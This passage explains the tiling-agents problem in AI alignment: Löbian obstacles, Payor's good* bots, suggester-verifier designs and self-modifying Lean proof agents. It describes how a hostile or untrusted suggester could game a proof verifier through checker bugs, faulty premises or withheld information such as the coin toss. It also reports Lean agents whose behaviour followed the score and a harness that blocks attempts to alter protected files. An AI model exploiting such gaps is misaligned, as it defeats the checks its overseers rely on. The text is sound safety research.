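Fallenstein found a way to keep a single rule, which the 2013 paper calls parametric polymorphism. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified number. The resulting theory, T_κ, has an axiom for each formula φ:

κ > 0 → (for every x, if T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1)).

T_κ therefore vouches for its own theorems, but only with κ lowered by 1. All its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, whichever number κ stands for:

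1. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms hold trivially.
2. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is n.
3. Now let κ be n + 1. If T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, n) is true by line 2. Since n is κ − 1, the axioms hold here too.

Löb's theorem does not make T_κ inconsistent, because T_κ cannot prove κ > 0. If κ > 0 were an axiom of T_κ, the theory would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

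Suppose one agent acts at each step. The agent at step t performs an action b only after proving in T_κ that the world will then be safe until step t + κ. Its successor acts at step t + 1, so it has to prove safety until step t + 1 + κ. If κ > 0, the parent can infer from this proof that the world will be safe until t + 1 + (κ − 1) = t + κ, as its own criterion requires. If κ = 0, the parent only has to know that the world is safe now. Every generation can therefore use the same theory and the same criterion.

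People outside the system know that these conclusions hold for every value of κ, so the world stays safe for as long as the line of agents continues. No agent in the line can prove this, because each proves only that the world is safe for κ more steps. The goal must also be one that can be stated step by step, which excludes goals such as "Somebody eventually presses the button."

### Assertible instead of true

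Weaver keeps the theory fixed by adding a notion weaker than truth. He calls a sentence assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, and he allows a theory to include statements about which of its own sentences are assertible. We write ■φ for "φ is assertible". His axioms include φ → ■φ and let one reason with assertible sentences in the usual way; for instance, if φ and φ → χ are both assertible, so is χ. They do not include ■φ → φ, because adopting that axiom would mean accepting every justification as sound, including those that rely on the axiom itself.

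We also can't assume "φ or not φ" when φ contains ■. These restrictions block the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but the first axiom implies that L is assertible, so L is false. With ■L → L, we could then infer that L is not assertible, which is L itself, a contradiction. Without it, the argument stops at "L is false".

Weaver takes a theory S that contains PA, adds ■ with its axioms, and then adds an axiom stating that all the others are assertible. The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, by going through a proof line by line. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, which rules out a proof of the consistency itself, because the theory cannot derive a statement from the fact that the statement is assertible.

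Under Weaver's "box rule", a proof of ■φ ("φ is assertible") permits any action that a proof of φ would permit. An agent that learns, from an assistant or by its own reasoning, that T proves an action safe can therefore take the action without seeing the proof. A proof of "Safe(b) or □Safe(b)" also permits b, since both halves imply that Safe(b) is assertible. And if the agent knows that each instance A(n) is provable, it can infer that "A(n) for every n" is assertible.

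Weaver proves that if S is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and never proves that such a sentence is assertible, assertibly assertible, and so on. Consistency of S is not enough. If S is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Building a successor that acts by itself is harder, because the successor's criterion may already contain a ■, and the parent's reasoning adds another. Weaver gives the agents different criteria to make room for it. He introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent performs b only after proving do(b) → ■^κ₁ G, which has κ₁ copies of ■ in front of the goal, and the second has to prove the same with κ₂. The parent can then reason as follows:

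1. If I build the successor, it will perform some action b, and it will have proved do(b) → ■^κ₂ G.
2. Every theorem is assertible, so this one is.
3. The successor does perform b, so do(b) is assertible too.
4. Therefore ■^κ₂ G is assertible. That adds one ■, which makes ■^κ₁ G.

No ordinary numbers satisfy all the equations between the constants, because κ₁ would have to be larger than every ordinary number. The theory should still be consistent, since any proof uses only finitely many of the equations. Weaver acknowledges that his own proposal has this nonstandard character, and he suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number".

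The box rule also gives less assurance of reaching the goal than it appears to. Line 1 requires only that the successor act, and building a third agent counts as acting. The derivation doesn't rule out an endless line in which every agent builds the next and none brings about G, much as nobody pressed the button in the procrastination paradox.

### A solution that its inventor calls cheating

Vladimir Slepnev tried to state the problem precisely enough that only a real solution would count. His *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* (2017), which grew out of a conversation with the decision theorist Wei Dai, describes a game with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the agent receives a program and a limit on computing time, and must say what the program returns. The agent doesn't have enough time to run the program, but it has enough to find a proof of the answer in PA. It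 submits its answer together with the source code of the agent that will play the next round.

A referee program runs each puzzle program to the end and compares the result with the agent's answer. It also checks whether a PA proof was available well within the limit. The agent scores a point if its answer is right or if no such proof was available, so it never loses a point on an unfair puzzle. The agent has access to its own code and the referee's, and the puzzles are so long that any fixed amount of work beforehand is negligible.

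Slepnev's agent, A, reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It ignores the puzzle at first and looks for a program B that would provably give the best total score if every copy of A handed all its work to B. It finds one that searches for a PA proof of the answer, returns that answer, and names A as the next player. A can prove that this B wins every round:

1. Every copy of A ignores its puzzle while choosing, so every copy chooses the same B.
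2. If no proof is available within the limit, the round counts as won.
3. If one is available, B finds a proof that the program returns some value. As with the registers, a wrong value would mean that PA is inconsistent.
4. PA is consistent, so B's answers are right.

The agent appears to respect all three principles. It cannot solve the puzzles in advance, it names itself as successor, and it uses one logic for both the puzzles and the choice of the next player. Slepnev still calls it cheating, because A decides everything before it looks at the puzzle and then repeats that decision each round. This amounts to approving an exact copy indirectly, though he could not say which further principle would rule it out. Whether A copies itself also depends on how it breaks ties, since a B that named itself as the next player would score just as well.

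One reply generalized this into a method in which an agent could use a strong theory only for a few decisions that its parent can simulate, and do the rest of its reasoning in PA. The reply also noted that a successor that has to use the strong theory to choose its own successor can do so only in ways its parent can predict, which may leave little room for improvement. Slepnev later noticed that A would also approve removing an inefficiency from its code, as long as the choice of B provably stayed the same. A might as well delete the code that makes the choice and install B permanently. He concluded that the next version of the problem should require real self-improvement, but didn't know how to formalize that.

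### The chocolate problem

Slepnev had also posed a simpler problem in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (June 2017). A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts as its successor another program Y, whose source code it can read. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence, so the length of proofs doesn't matter.

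A program that takes the chocolate and refuses every successor is a winner, and so is one that accepts only exact copies of itself. If X instead accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner, X is also a winner, but it cannot accept itself.

A natural repair is to have X accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, but it also accepts every loser. Suppose PA proves this sentence for some Y. Then X accepts Y, and since winners accept only winners, if X is a winner, so is Y. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the sentence itself, for every Y.

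Slepnev avoids this by counting the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X now accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't either. X takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no successor X accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two. Then its successors can't lose in two steps either, so X can't lose in three, and so on for every number of steps.

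The argument from Löb's theorem does not apply to this rule. If X accepts Y and X cannot lose within n + 1 steps, then Y cannot lose within n steps, but the rule requires Y to last as long as X. This one-step difference prevents X from approving a program merely because X approves it.

X accepts itself, some modifications of itself, and every program that PA proves to be a winner. Wei Dai proposed another rule, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and that Y accepts only successors X would accept. Slepnev found a program that his own rule accepts and Dai's does not.

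The names of these rules come from work on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Accepting exact copies corresponds to cooperating only with one's twin. In *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), Slepnev argues that cooperation and self-modification are difficult for the same reason. In both, an agent needs to know that another agent's choices will serve its goals, although it cannot fully understand an agent as complex as itself.

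### Proving that proofs will exist

James Payor took up the chocolate problem in *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025). He calls a bot good if it takes the chocolate and so does every later bot in any chain where each bot accepts the next. His first bot takes the chocolate, and it accepts a bot Y if T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, this first bot is good.

To accept itself, the bot would need a proof in T that it is good, which comes to the following:

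for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

If Y refuses chocolate, T can refute good(Y), so a proof of this sentence in T would yield a proof in T of T's own consistency, which is the Löbian obstacle again.

Payor then changes what the bot has to prove. He defines a second property, good*, by

good*(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □good*(Y).

The definition mentions good* only inside □, so the diagonal method can produce it. The new bot, Bot*, takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves good*(Y). It does accept itself:

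1. By definition, good*(Bot*) holds if Bot* takes the chocolate and, for every Y that it accepts, □good*(Y).
2. Bot* takes the chocolate.
3. Bot* accepts Y exactly when □good*(Y). So the second condition is "for every Y, if □good*(Y), then □good*(Y)".
4. T can prove all this from the bot's definition. So T ⊢ good*(Bot*), and Bot* accepts itself.

Bot* proves that whenever its successor accepts another bot, a proof of good* for that bot will exist. It does not prove that its successor's successors will take the chocolate, but someone who believes that T is sound can conclude that they will. If T proves good*(Y), then Y takes the chocolate, and T proves good* of every bot that Y accepts. Those bots therefore take the chocolate too, and the same argument applies to every later generation.

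Bot* is also no stricter than the first bot. Let H be "for every X, if □good(X), then □good*(X)". We reason in T, assuming that T proves H:

1. Suppose T proves good(X). Then T proves that X takes the chocolate.
2. If X accepts some Y, a finite computation or a proof confirms it. T can therefore prove that X accepts Y, and since it proves good(X), it also proves good(Y).
3. T can carry out step 2 itself for every Y. It also has H, so it concludes that □good*(Y) for every Y that X accepts.
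4. Together with step 1, this means that T proves good*(X). So H holds.

This shows that T ⊢ □H → H, so T ⊢ H by Löb's theorem. Bot* therefore accepts every successor that the first bot accepts. It also accepts the first bot, since H is what Bot* needs to prove to accept it.

A commenter worried that many different properties might satisfy the definition of good*, so that Bot* would trust exact copies of itself but not bots built on another such property. The commenter withdrew the objection because all such properties are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem. The equivalence argument resembles the uniqueness proof for the descending sequences.

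Payor's rule avoids the problems of the two criteria that failed in 2013. Under the first, the parent had □P(b) but needed P(b). A bot that accepts Y under Payor's rule has a proof of good*(Y), and good* requires exactly that proof, so the parent never has to infer good*(Y) from □good*(Y). The second criterion referred to itself and approved everything, since Q(b) holds if b is safe or Q(b) is provable. In contrast, good*(X) requires X both to take the chocolate and to have provably good* successors. T can therefore prove that any bot that refuses chocolate is not good*, whatever successors it accepts.

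But the older failure comes back if the successor reasons slightly differently. Consider a bot Z that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that T proves good*(Y). If T is sound, Z is as trustworthy as Bot*. To accept Z, Bot* needs a proof that, for every Y, if T proves that T proves good*(Y), then T proves good*(Y). When Y refuses chocolate, this amounts to "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, if T proved this, it would also prove its own inconsistency. No sound theory does that, so Bot* can't find the proof it needs and rejects Z.

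Payor considers letting the bot use any number of layers of proof, but expects new difficulties. The second failed criterion indicates what they would be. Suppose that both good* and the bot's rule required only that some number of layers exists. The new bot would accept itself and Z. It would still reject a bot that acts on a proof that some number of layers exists, because it would have to infer "some number of layers exists" from "T proves that some number of layers exists", which is the step that failed in 2013.

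Payor's own explanation is that an agent gets into trouble when it relies on one proof of fixed length to guarantee later proofs of every length, and that it does better to show that each later decision will come with its own proof. He marks the claim about fixed lengths "citation needed", credits the idea behind the construction to a forum comment from 13 years earlier, and calls the result brittle.

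He also thinks the change adapts to the other standard versions of the problem. It can, but with a drawback that is hard to see in the chocolate problem, which already treats outward behavior and successors as separate questions. There, the parent can read in Y's code that Y will take the chocolate, but a parent cannot foresee which actions an agent that acts on the world will choose. If good* required those actions to be safe, the parent would have to get from □Safe(b) to Safe(b), which is the original obstacle. If good* required only □Safe(b), the agent would have one rule for building successors and another for everything else, so it would again need a boundary between the two.

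The chocolate problem also requires something of every bot in the line, so no bot can leave the task to the next. In the button problem, one might call a bot good if it presses the button or builds a successor that T proves is good. A bot that only builds copies of itself would then be good if T proved it good. By Löb's theorem, T does prove it good, so the bot counts as good even though no bot ever presses the button.

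## An untrusted suggester and a trusted proof checker

An agent that acts only on proofs has to find them. This may take guesswork, trial and error or a huge program that nobody fully understands, and it is hard to prove anything about such methods. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore divide the agent into two parts. The suggester may use any method to propose actions, each with a proof that the action meets the agent's criterion. The verifier only checks the proofs. If a proof is valid, the verifier passes the action to the motors, and otherwise it does nothing.

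The verifier can be a short program, because it only has to check that each step of a proof is valid and that the last line is the required sentence about this particular action.

### What the parent has to prove

In the parent's five-line proof, the successor's design matters mainly in line 1, which states that the successor acts only on proofs in T′. The parent can establish this by reading the verifier's code and following the connection from the verifier to the motors. It also has to show that the suggester has no route to the motors except through the verifier, and that it cannot overwrite the verifier, its axioms or the sentence it requires.

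The parent doesn't need to prove anything else about the suggester. If the suggester is incompetent, the verifier rejects its faulty proofs and the environment ends up in the null outcome. If the suggester is hostile, it can still cause only actions that T′ proves lead to ∅ or G. The parent can therefore approve a successor whose suggester is too complicated to analyze, as the Vingean principle requires. But the parent still has to trust the verifier's theory, so the Löbian obstacle in line 2 remains.

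In one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's examples, the suggester is a group of untrusted human helpers. They propose actions inside a virtual world, and the verifier carries out only those that come with a valid proof. A parent could hardly prove anything about what the helpers will propose, because nobody can inspect a person's source code. The parent doesn't need such a proof as long as the helpers can affect the virtual world only through the verifier. A helper who wanted to cause damage would have to find a damaging action that provably leads to ∅ or G.

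The virtual setting makes the example easier because the world's rules are a program. A proof about an action's effects can therefore be exact, and the designers control every way of influencing what happens. In a physical building, a helper whose proposal failed the check could still flip the switch by hand. A software helper also needs precautions, because it uses power and memory and may affect other programs on the same machine before it proposes anything.

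### The 2014 algorithm

Fallenstein and Soares replace the null outcome with a fallback policy, π_fb, which specifies a default action for every observation. They also replace the single goal with expected utility. EU(o, a) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good it is, on average, to take action a after observation o. The agent works as follows:

1. It makes an observation o.
2. It runs the suggester on o. The suggester returns either an error or an action a with a supposed proof, in the theory T, that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).
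3. The verifier checks that the proof is valid and that it proves this inequality for this a and this o.
4. If the proof passes, the agent performs a. Otherwise it performs π_fb(o).

Fallenstein and Soares call the inequality the target theorem. The term comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, a related design for programs that rewrite themselves.

Suppose the agent runs a power station, and the fallback is to leave all the settings alone. The agent observes that demand is rising, and the suggester proposes starting a second turbine. If there is a gap in line 4,000 of the proof that starting the turbine is at least as good as the fallback, the agent leaves the settings alone.

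The agent never has to calculate an expected utility from the set-theoretic definition of EU, because a proof can compare two quantities without computing either. For instance, one can prove that 17^900 + 1 is larger than 17^900 without multiplying anything out. But the suggester and the fallback policy must be programs the agent can run.

Whatever the agent observes, its expected utility is guaranteed to be at least as high as the fallback's. If the agent performs the fallback action, the two are equal. If it performs another action, there is a proof of the inequality in T, so the inequality is true if T is sound. If T were unsound, even a verifier that worked perfectly would accept harmful actions. With the 2013 theory T−0, for example, the verifier would accept a valid proof that somebody will press the button even if the agent waits.

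Fallenstein and Soares connect the two parts to a phrase of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The verifier makes the agent "almost certainly not destructive" if the fallback is to do nothing, which they consider at least unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester has to make it "probably beneficial". But a bad fallback makes the verifier's guarantee weak. If an agent is flying a plane and its fallback is to let go of the controls, the verifier will accept any action that provably turns out no worse than that.

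### Errors in the checker

The guarantee also assumes that the verifier's program implements T correctly. John Harrison discusses this problem in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, a paper about a proof checker in the HOL family. He regards the mainstream checkers as far more reliable than proofs written by hand. Even so, somebody once announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, and the result turned out to come from a bug.

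Past versions of HOL contained mistakes in the logic as well as in the code. Early versions allowed a definition to depend on a type of object that the defined term did not mention. For example, a user could define c as the statement "all objects of type α are equal", where α can stand for any type. If α has one object, c is true, and if α has two, c is false. Since c is the same statement in both cases, the system can prove a contradiction, and from that it can prove anything.

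A mathematician trying to prove a particular theorem is unlikely to find such a mistake by accident. A suggester is riskier because it may search for anything the verifier accepts, including a contradiction. With a contradiction, it could prove that any action is at least as good as the fallback. A checker reliable enough for mathematicians may therefore not be reliable enough for this design.

### Why withheld knowledge does no harm in logic

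Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, which makes the design practical because a small verifier can keep up with a large suggester. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attribute the design's safety to logical proof being monotonic. If a sentence follows from some premises, it still follows when one adds more premises.

The suggester may know many things that the verifier does not, but it can't mislead the verifier by withholding them. No further fact can undo a valid proof, whereas in ordinary reasoning an adviser can mislead people by leaving out an important fact. If the verifier has a proof that writing 2 and 6 to the registers achieves the goal, that proof holds whatever else the suggester knows. By keeping quiet, the suggester can only deprive the agent of a good action, in which case the agent does nothing.

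This protection depends on the verifier's premises being true. Suppose the verifier assumes that the display showing the required sum and product always works, but the suggester has discovered that it sometimes gets stuck on old numbers. The suggester could wait until the display is stuck and propose writing a pair that fits the old numbers. The proof would be valid even though the action was wrong. Telling the verifier about the fault would make its premises contradictory, but the same conclusion would still follow from them. Monotonicity therefore offers little protection when the premises are only probably true, as most premises about the physical world are.

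### The coin

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show how the design fails once it uses probabilities. Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin, and an action pays $50 if the coin landed heads and $10 if it landed tails. The expected payoff is $30 (the paper gives $25). The agent may take any action with an expected payoff of at least $20, so a verifier that has not seen the coin approves this one.

A suggester that has seen the coin can choose to propose the action only when the coin landed tails. The agent then gets $10 every time it acts, even though the verifier's calculation is correct. If doing nothing pays $20, the agent gets $20 on heads and $10 on tails, an average of $15. It would average $20 by ignoring the suggester and $30 by always taking the action.

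Checking this proposal only requires averaging two numbers, so ease of checking cannot be what made the original design safe. The difference is that probabilities, unlike proofs, are not monotonic. Learning that the coin landed tails lowers the expected payoff from $30 to $10, and the suggester can withhold that information.

A more careful verifier could treat the proposal as evidence about the coin. Suppose the suggester always proposes the action on tails, and proposes it on heads with probability q. Given a proposal, the probability of heads is q/(1 + q), so the expected payoff is (50q + 10)/(1 + q) dollars. This is at least $20 only if q is at least 1/3. The check therefore requires knowing how the suggester chooses its proposals, which the design was meant to make unnecessary.

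The 2013 rule that an agent must observe every uncertain variable before it acts partly repairs this. If the verifier has to see the coin, it approves the action on heads and rejects it on tails, so the suggester has no private knowledge to exploit. But the agent can no longer act under uncertainty. It cannot accept the $30 bet before the toss, and it could not plant a crop without knowing the summer's weather. Somebody also has to decide which variables are relevant, and the suggester could exploit any variable left off the list, as it did the coin.

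The 2014 model avoids the problem by making the suggester a deterministic program whose only input is the agent's observation. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) writes the target theorem as a comparison of the two expected utilities given that same observation. Any information about the coin that reaches the suggester is therefore included in the comparison too.

The suggester could still work out a mathematical fact that the verifier has not, such as a distant digit of π. Suppose the payoff is $50 if the digit is even and $10 if it is odd. If EU is defined by the actual payoff, it equals the utility of either $50 or $10, and a sound theory cannot prove that it equals the utility of $30. The suggester therefore gains nothing by hiding the digit. This protection would fail if the suggester had its own source of information about the world, such as an internet connection or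 a record of earlier observations that the target theorem left out.

### What the checker leaves open

The verifier rules out some actions, and the suggester determines which of the remaining ones the agent takes. In the register example, writing 2 and 6 is as acceptable as writing 6 and 2, and the choice hardly matters. It matters more if the goal is that a door is open by noon. The suggester might be able to prove that unlocking the door achieves this and that blowing it off its hinges does too, and the verifier would approve either proposal. In the 2014 version, too, an action only has to be as good as the fallback, even if the suggester could have proposed something much better.

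An agent that never does anything useful can satisfy the guarantee, for instance if its suggester always returns an error. The same is true of the 2013 criterion. Fallenstein and Soares also assume that the suggester always returns something. A real suggester might search forever, and the agent would then perform neither a proposed action nor the fallback. The designers would have to add a time limit that the suggester cannot change.

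The verifier also cannot check whether the formal goal expresses what the designers meant. They may have wanted a door that still closes afterwards, but if the goal requires only that it be open by noon, the proof about the explosives is correct. A better suggester can make this problem worse, because it searches through more actions and is more likely to find one that satisfies the formal goal but defeats its purpose.

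### Self-modifying proof agents in Lean

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that uses a fixed proof checker to judge agents that rewrite their own code. The agents had to prove mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

The agents may change their method of searching for proofs, their instructions to the language model, their software tools and even the procedure by which they rewrite themselves. The language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, stays the same. So does a trusted program that runs Lean, keeps the scores and manages the set of test problems. This program is protected in several ways:

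- It ignores what an agent reports about its own success and checks the returned proof against the original statement.
- It rejects proofs that contain top-level Lean commands, which an agent could use to substitute a different theorem, and proofs that contain "sorry" or "admit", which let a user skip a step.
- It runs the agents' code in separate processes on a copy of their files, and stops any attempt after 20 minutes.
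- It reverts or rejects any change to the protected files and records the attempt.

These measures stand in for the parent's proof that the suggester cannot act on its own, but they are ordinary security engineering and could have gaps that a proof would have revealed.

In each generation, the system adds up to three new versions of the agent. A new version must first run and return its output in the right form. It then attempts 76 problems, and the system is more likely to choose versions with higher scores as parents for later ones. Once the best version solves more than 30% of the problems, the system starts replacing the ones that every version in the generation solved. The replacements get harder as the best version masters each level of difficulty.

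Li and colleagues tested the agents on 244 other problems from miniF2F, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. The original agent solved 12.7% of them. A version from the second generation solved 38.9%, and the best version, from the fifteenth, solved 45.1%. In a second run, in which the 76 problems never changed, the best version solved 32.0%. This comparison somewhat favors the first run, because the researchers tested nine versions from it and only two from the second. They also ran each experiment only once, so the difference could partly be luck. Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed system that uses a different language model, solves 99.2%.

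The agents' behavior also depended heavily on what the score counted. Each attempt had to include a record of the intermediate claims in the proof, but only the final theorem earned credit, so the agents had no incentive to have those claims checked. The most successful versions mostly wrote a whole proof at once, read Lean's error messages and tried again. One version identified the change that would let Lean check intermediate claims separately, but didn't make it. Another version's records contained 173 claims that Lean had verified and 958 that were only labels.

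The fixed checker guarantees that a problem counts as solved only if the agent has proved it, provided that Lean and the trusted program work correctly. As in the 2013 design, it doesn't matter how the agent found the proof or what it left unsaid. But the system proves nothing about how well a new version will perform. One version that allowed itself 20 to 25 attempts at repairing each proof solved only 3 of the 76 problems, and the system discovered this by running it. Testing new versions by running them is a sensible way to develop theorem provers, since a bad version only wastes computing time, but a parent that builds a successor to run power stations needs to know beforehand that the successor will do no harm.

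The Löbian obstacle does not arise for the Lean agents because none of them has to trust another's reasoning. They all submit their proofs to the same checker, which none of them may change. This requires a fixed boundary between the agent and the trusted program, contrary to the naturalistic principle. For example, an agent that found a faster way to check proofs could not replace Lean with it.

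Other self-improving systems let the judge change. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an evaluator scores different versions of an agent and stays the same during each phase. At the end of a phase, a new evaluator can replace it if the new one does better on examples with known correct answers. The system then discards the old evaluator's scores. This approach can improve agents at tasks that have no mechanical proof checker, such as writing scientific papers, but the case for trusting a new evaluator rests on a limited set of examples.

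To justify replacing its proof checker with a proof, a system has to reason about the new checker. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) developed tools for this kind of reasoning in HOL. They wanted to verify systems that can replace every part of themselves, including the mechanism that carries out the replacement, while always keeping some safety property. They also extended the tools so that this reasoning can be used more than once, which could let a system justify a replacement that will itself make replacements.

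## When a suggester-verifier agent can approve another one

A suggester-verifier agent treats building a successor like any other action, so it needs a proof of the target theorem before building one. Fallenstein and Soares give conditions under which such a proof exists for a successor of the same design, even if the parent doesn't understand the successor's suggester.

### The conditions and the proof

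Suppose the parent has observed o and is considering an action a that would replace it with a successor whose policy is π′. The successor will observe o′ and take the action π′(o′), which is its fallback action π′_fb(o′) if its suggester fails. Let EU′(o′, a′) be the expected utility if the successor takes action a′ after observing o′, and let P(o′) be the probability that the successor starts up as intended and observes o′. The remaining probability, P(fail), covers everything that could go wrong with the installation, and U_fail is the expected utility in that case.

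The parent reasons in T and the successor's verifier uses T′. The conditions are:

1. Installation: T ⊢ EU(o, a) = P(fail)·U_fail + Σ P(o′)·EU′(o′, π′(o′)), where Σ adds up the terms for all observations o′. In other words, the action really installs π′, apart from the known risk of failure.
2. Fallback: T ⊢ P(fail)·U_fail + Σ P(o′)·EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)). If the successor only ever used its fallback, the parent would still do at least as well as with its own.
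3. Design: T proves that, for every o′, the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action a′ for which T′ proves EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)).
4. Soundness: T proves the soundness schema of T′.

The parent can then prove the target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)), by reasoning in T:

1. Take any observation o′. If the successor takes its fallback action, it does exactly as well as its fallback.
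2. Otherwise, by the design condition, T′ proves that the action is at least as good as the fallback, and by the soundness condition this is true. So EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) for every o′.
3. Multiply each of these inequalities by P(o′), add them up, and add P(fail)·U_fail to both sides. The left side is now EU(o, a), by the installation condition.
4. By the fallback condition, the right side is at least EU(o, π_fb(o)), which gives the target theorem.

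The parent proves the design condition from the successor's code without having to work out π′(o′) for any observation, so the proof respects the Vingean principle. As Soares notes, the successor's program may differ from the parent's as long as this condition holds.

### A numerical case

Suppose the parent runs a power station, and its fallback of leaving everything alone is worth 0.5. It is considering new control software. The installation fails with probability 0.1, which leaves the station worth 0.2. If it succeeds, the new software's fallback yields 0.6 on average. The left side of the fallback condition is then

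0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56,

which is more than 0.5, so the condition holds. With these payoffs, it would hold for any failure probability up to 0.25.

The new fallback doesn't have to be good after every observation. The 0.6 might be the average of 0.7 on calm days and 0.5 on stormy days, with both equally likely. If the successor finds an action worth 0.8 on calm days, the installation is actually worth 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.605. The parent can approve the software without knowing about this action.

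Nothing the successor's suggester might achieve counts toward the condition. Suppose the new software keeps the old fallback, worth 0.5, but has a suggester that raises the average to 0.9. Installing it is worth 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83. With the fallback alone, however, the total is 0.47, which is below 0.5, so the parent cannot approve the software by this proof. The theorem also allows a change for the worse. The parent may replace software that would in fact achieve 0.8 with software that is worth 0.56 and whose suggester never finds anything, because 0.56 is above the old fallback.

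One could avoid such losses by making "keep the present agent" the fallback, which is essentially how Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works, but Fallenstein and Soares found that their proof then fails. A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. It cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, and if the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a faulty proof in favor of any action, including the best one. The machine therefore cannot rule out that carrying on unchanged would be optimal.

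No set of conditions would let an agent approve every good change by proof. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider programs that score 1 if they output 1 on a certain input, and 0 if they output anything else or run forever. Replacing p with q is an improvement if q scores 1 and p scores 0. By going through all possible proofs, a computer can list every replacement that a given proof checker would ever accept. But no computer can list exactly the real improvements, because that would also give a list of all the programs that score 0, including those that run forever. A sound checker must therefore miss infinitely many improvements, since if it missed only finitely many, one could complete its list by adding them by hand. Requiring only that q be at least as good as p doesn't help, because when q scores 0, one must still show that p does.

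### Successors in a causal graph

In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares restates the theorem for environments that can be drawn as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The parent is a variable A with an arrow from its observation O. It can build a successor if an arrow leads from A to another variable A′ and the parent can program A′ to follow the policy π′ in responding to its own observation O′. The expression do(A := a) means setting A to a from outside and leaving the rest of the graph as it is. EU(o, a) then becomes E[U | O = o, do(A := a)], the expected utility given the observation and this intervention.

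In the simpler version, the parent can prove that the installation succeeds with probability 1. If we leave out the observation o and the intervention do(A := a), which apply throughout except in the value of the old fallback, the argument is:

E[U] = E[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))] ≥ E[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))] ≥ the value of the old fallback.

The equality holds because the installation is certain to succeed. The next step uses the design and soundness conditions, and the last step is the fallback condition.

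Real installations can fail, for instance because a cosmic ray flips a bit or another agent tries to program A′ at the same time. Soares therefore gives a second version. Let p be the probability that A′ does not act as π′ prescribes. The fallback condition becomes:

p·E[U | A′ ≠ π′(O′)] + (1 − p)·E[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))] ≥ the value of the old fallback.

The power station satisfies this condition with the same sum as before, 0.56.

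The proof of the second version treats the expected utility given that the installation succeeds as equal to the expected utility if one sets A′ from outside. These can differ when whatever makes the installation fail also affects the utility in other ways. Suppose the installation fails exactly when there is a heat wave, which has probability 0.1, and a failed installation yields a utility of 0.2. The new software always uses its fallback, which would be worth 1 in a heat wave and 0.5 otherwise. Setting A′ from outside is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average, so the left side of the condition is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.515, and the parent may install the software. But the software runs only when there is no heat wave, so installing it is worth 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47, less than the old fallback. Soares avoids the problem when he translates the causal graph back into the notation of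 the 2014 theorem, because he defines EU′ there as conditional on the installation succeeding.

MIRI's *New Report* introduces Botworld, a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents. It is a grid world in which robots can rewrite themselves and build other robots. Soares turns Botworld into a causal graph and concludes that a robot with enough knowledge of the rules can prove that an installation will succeed, both for its own next version and for any new robot it can construct.

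### Which theories satisfy the soundness condition

The first three conditions concern the environment and the successor's code. The soundness condition depends only on T and T′, and it cannot hold for a consistent theory when T′ = T. If it held, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is at least as good as the new fallback. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this would make the new fallback the worst of all possible policies. At the power station, T would prove that blowing up a turbine is no worse than leaving it alone.

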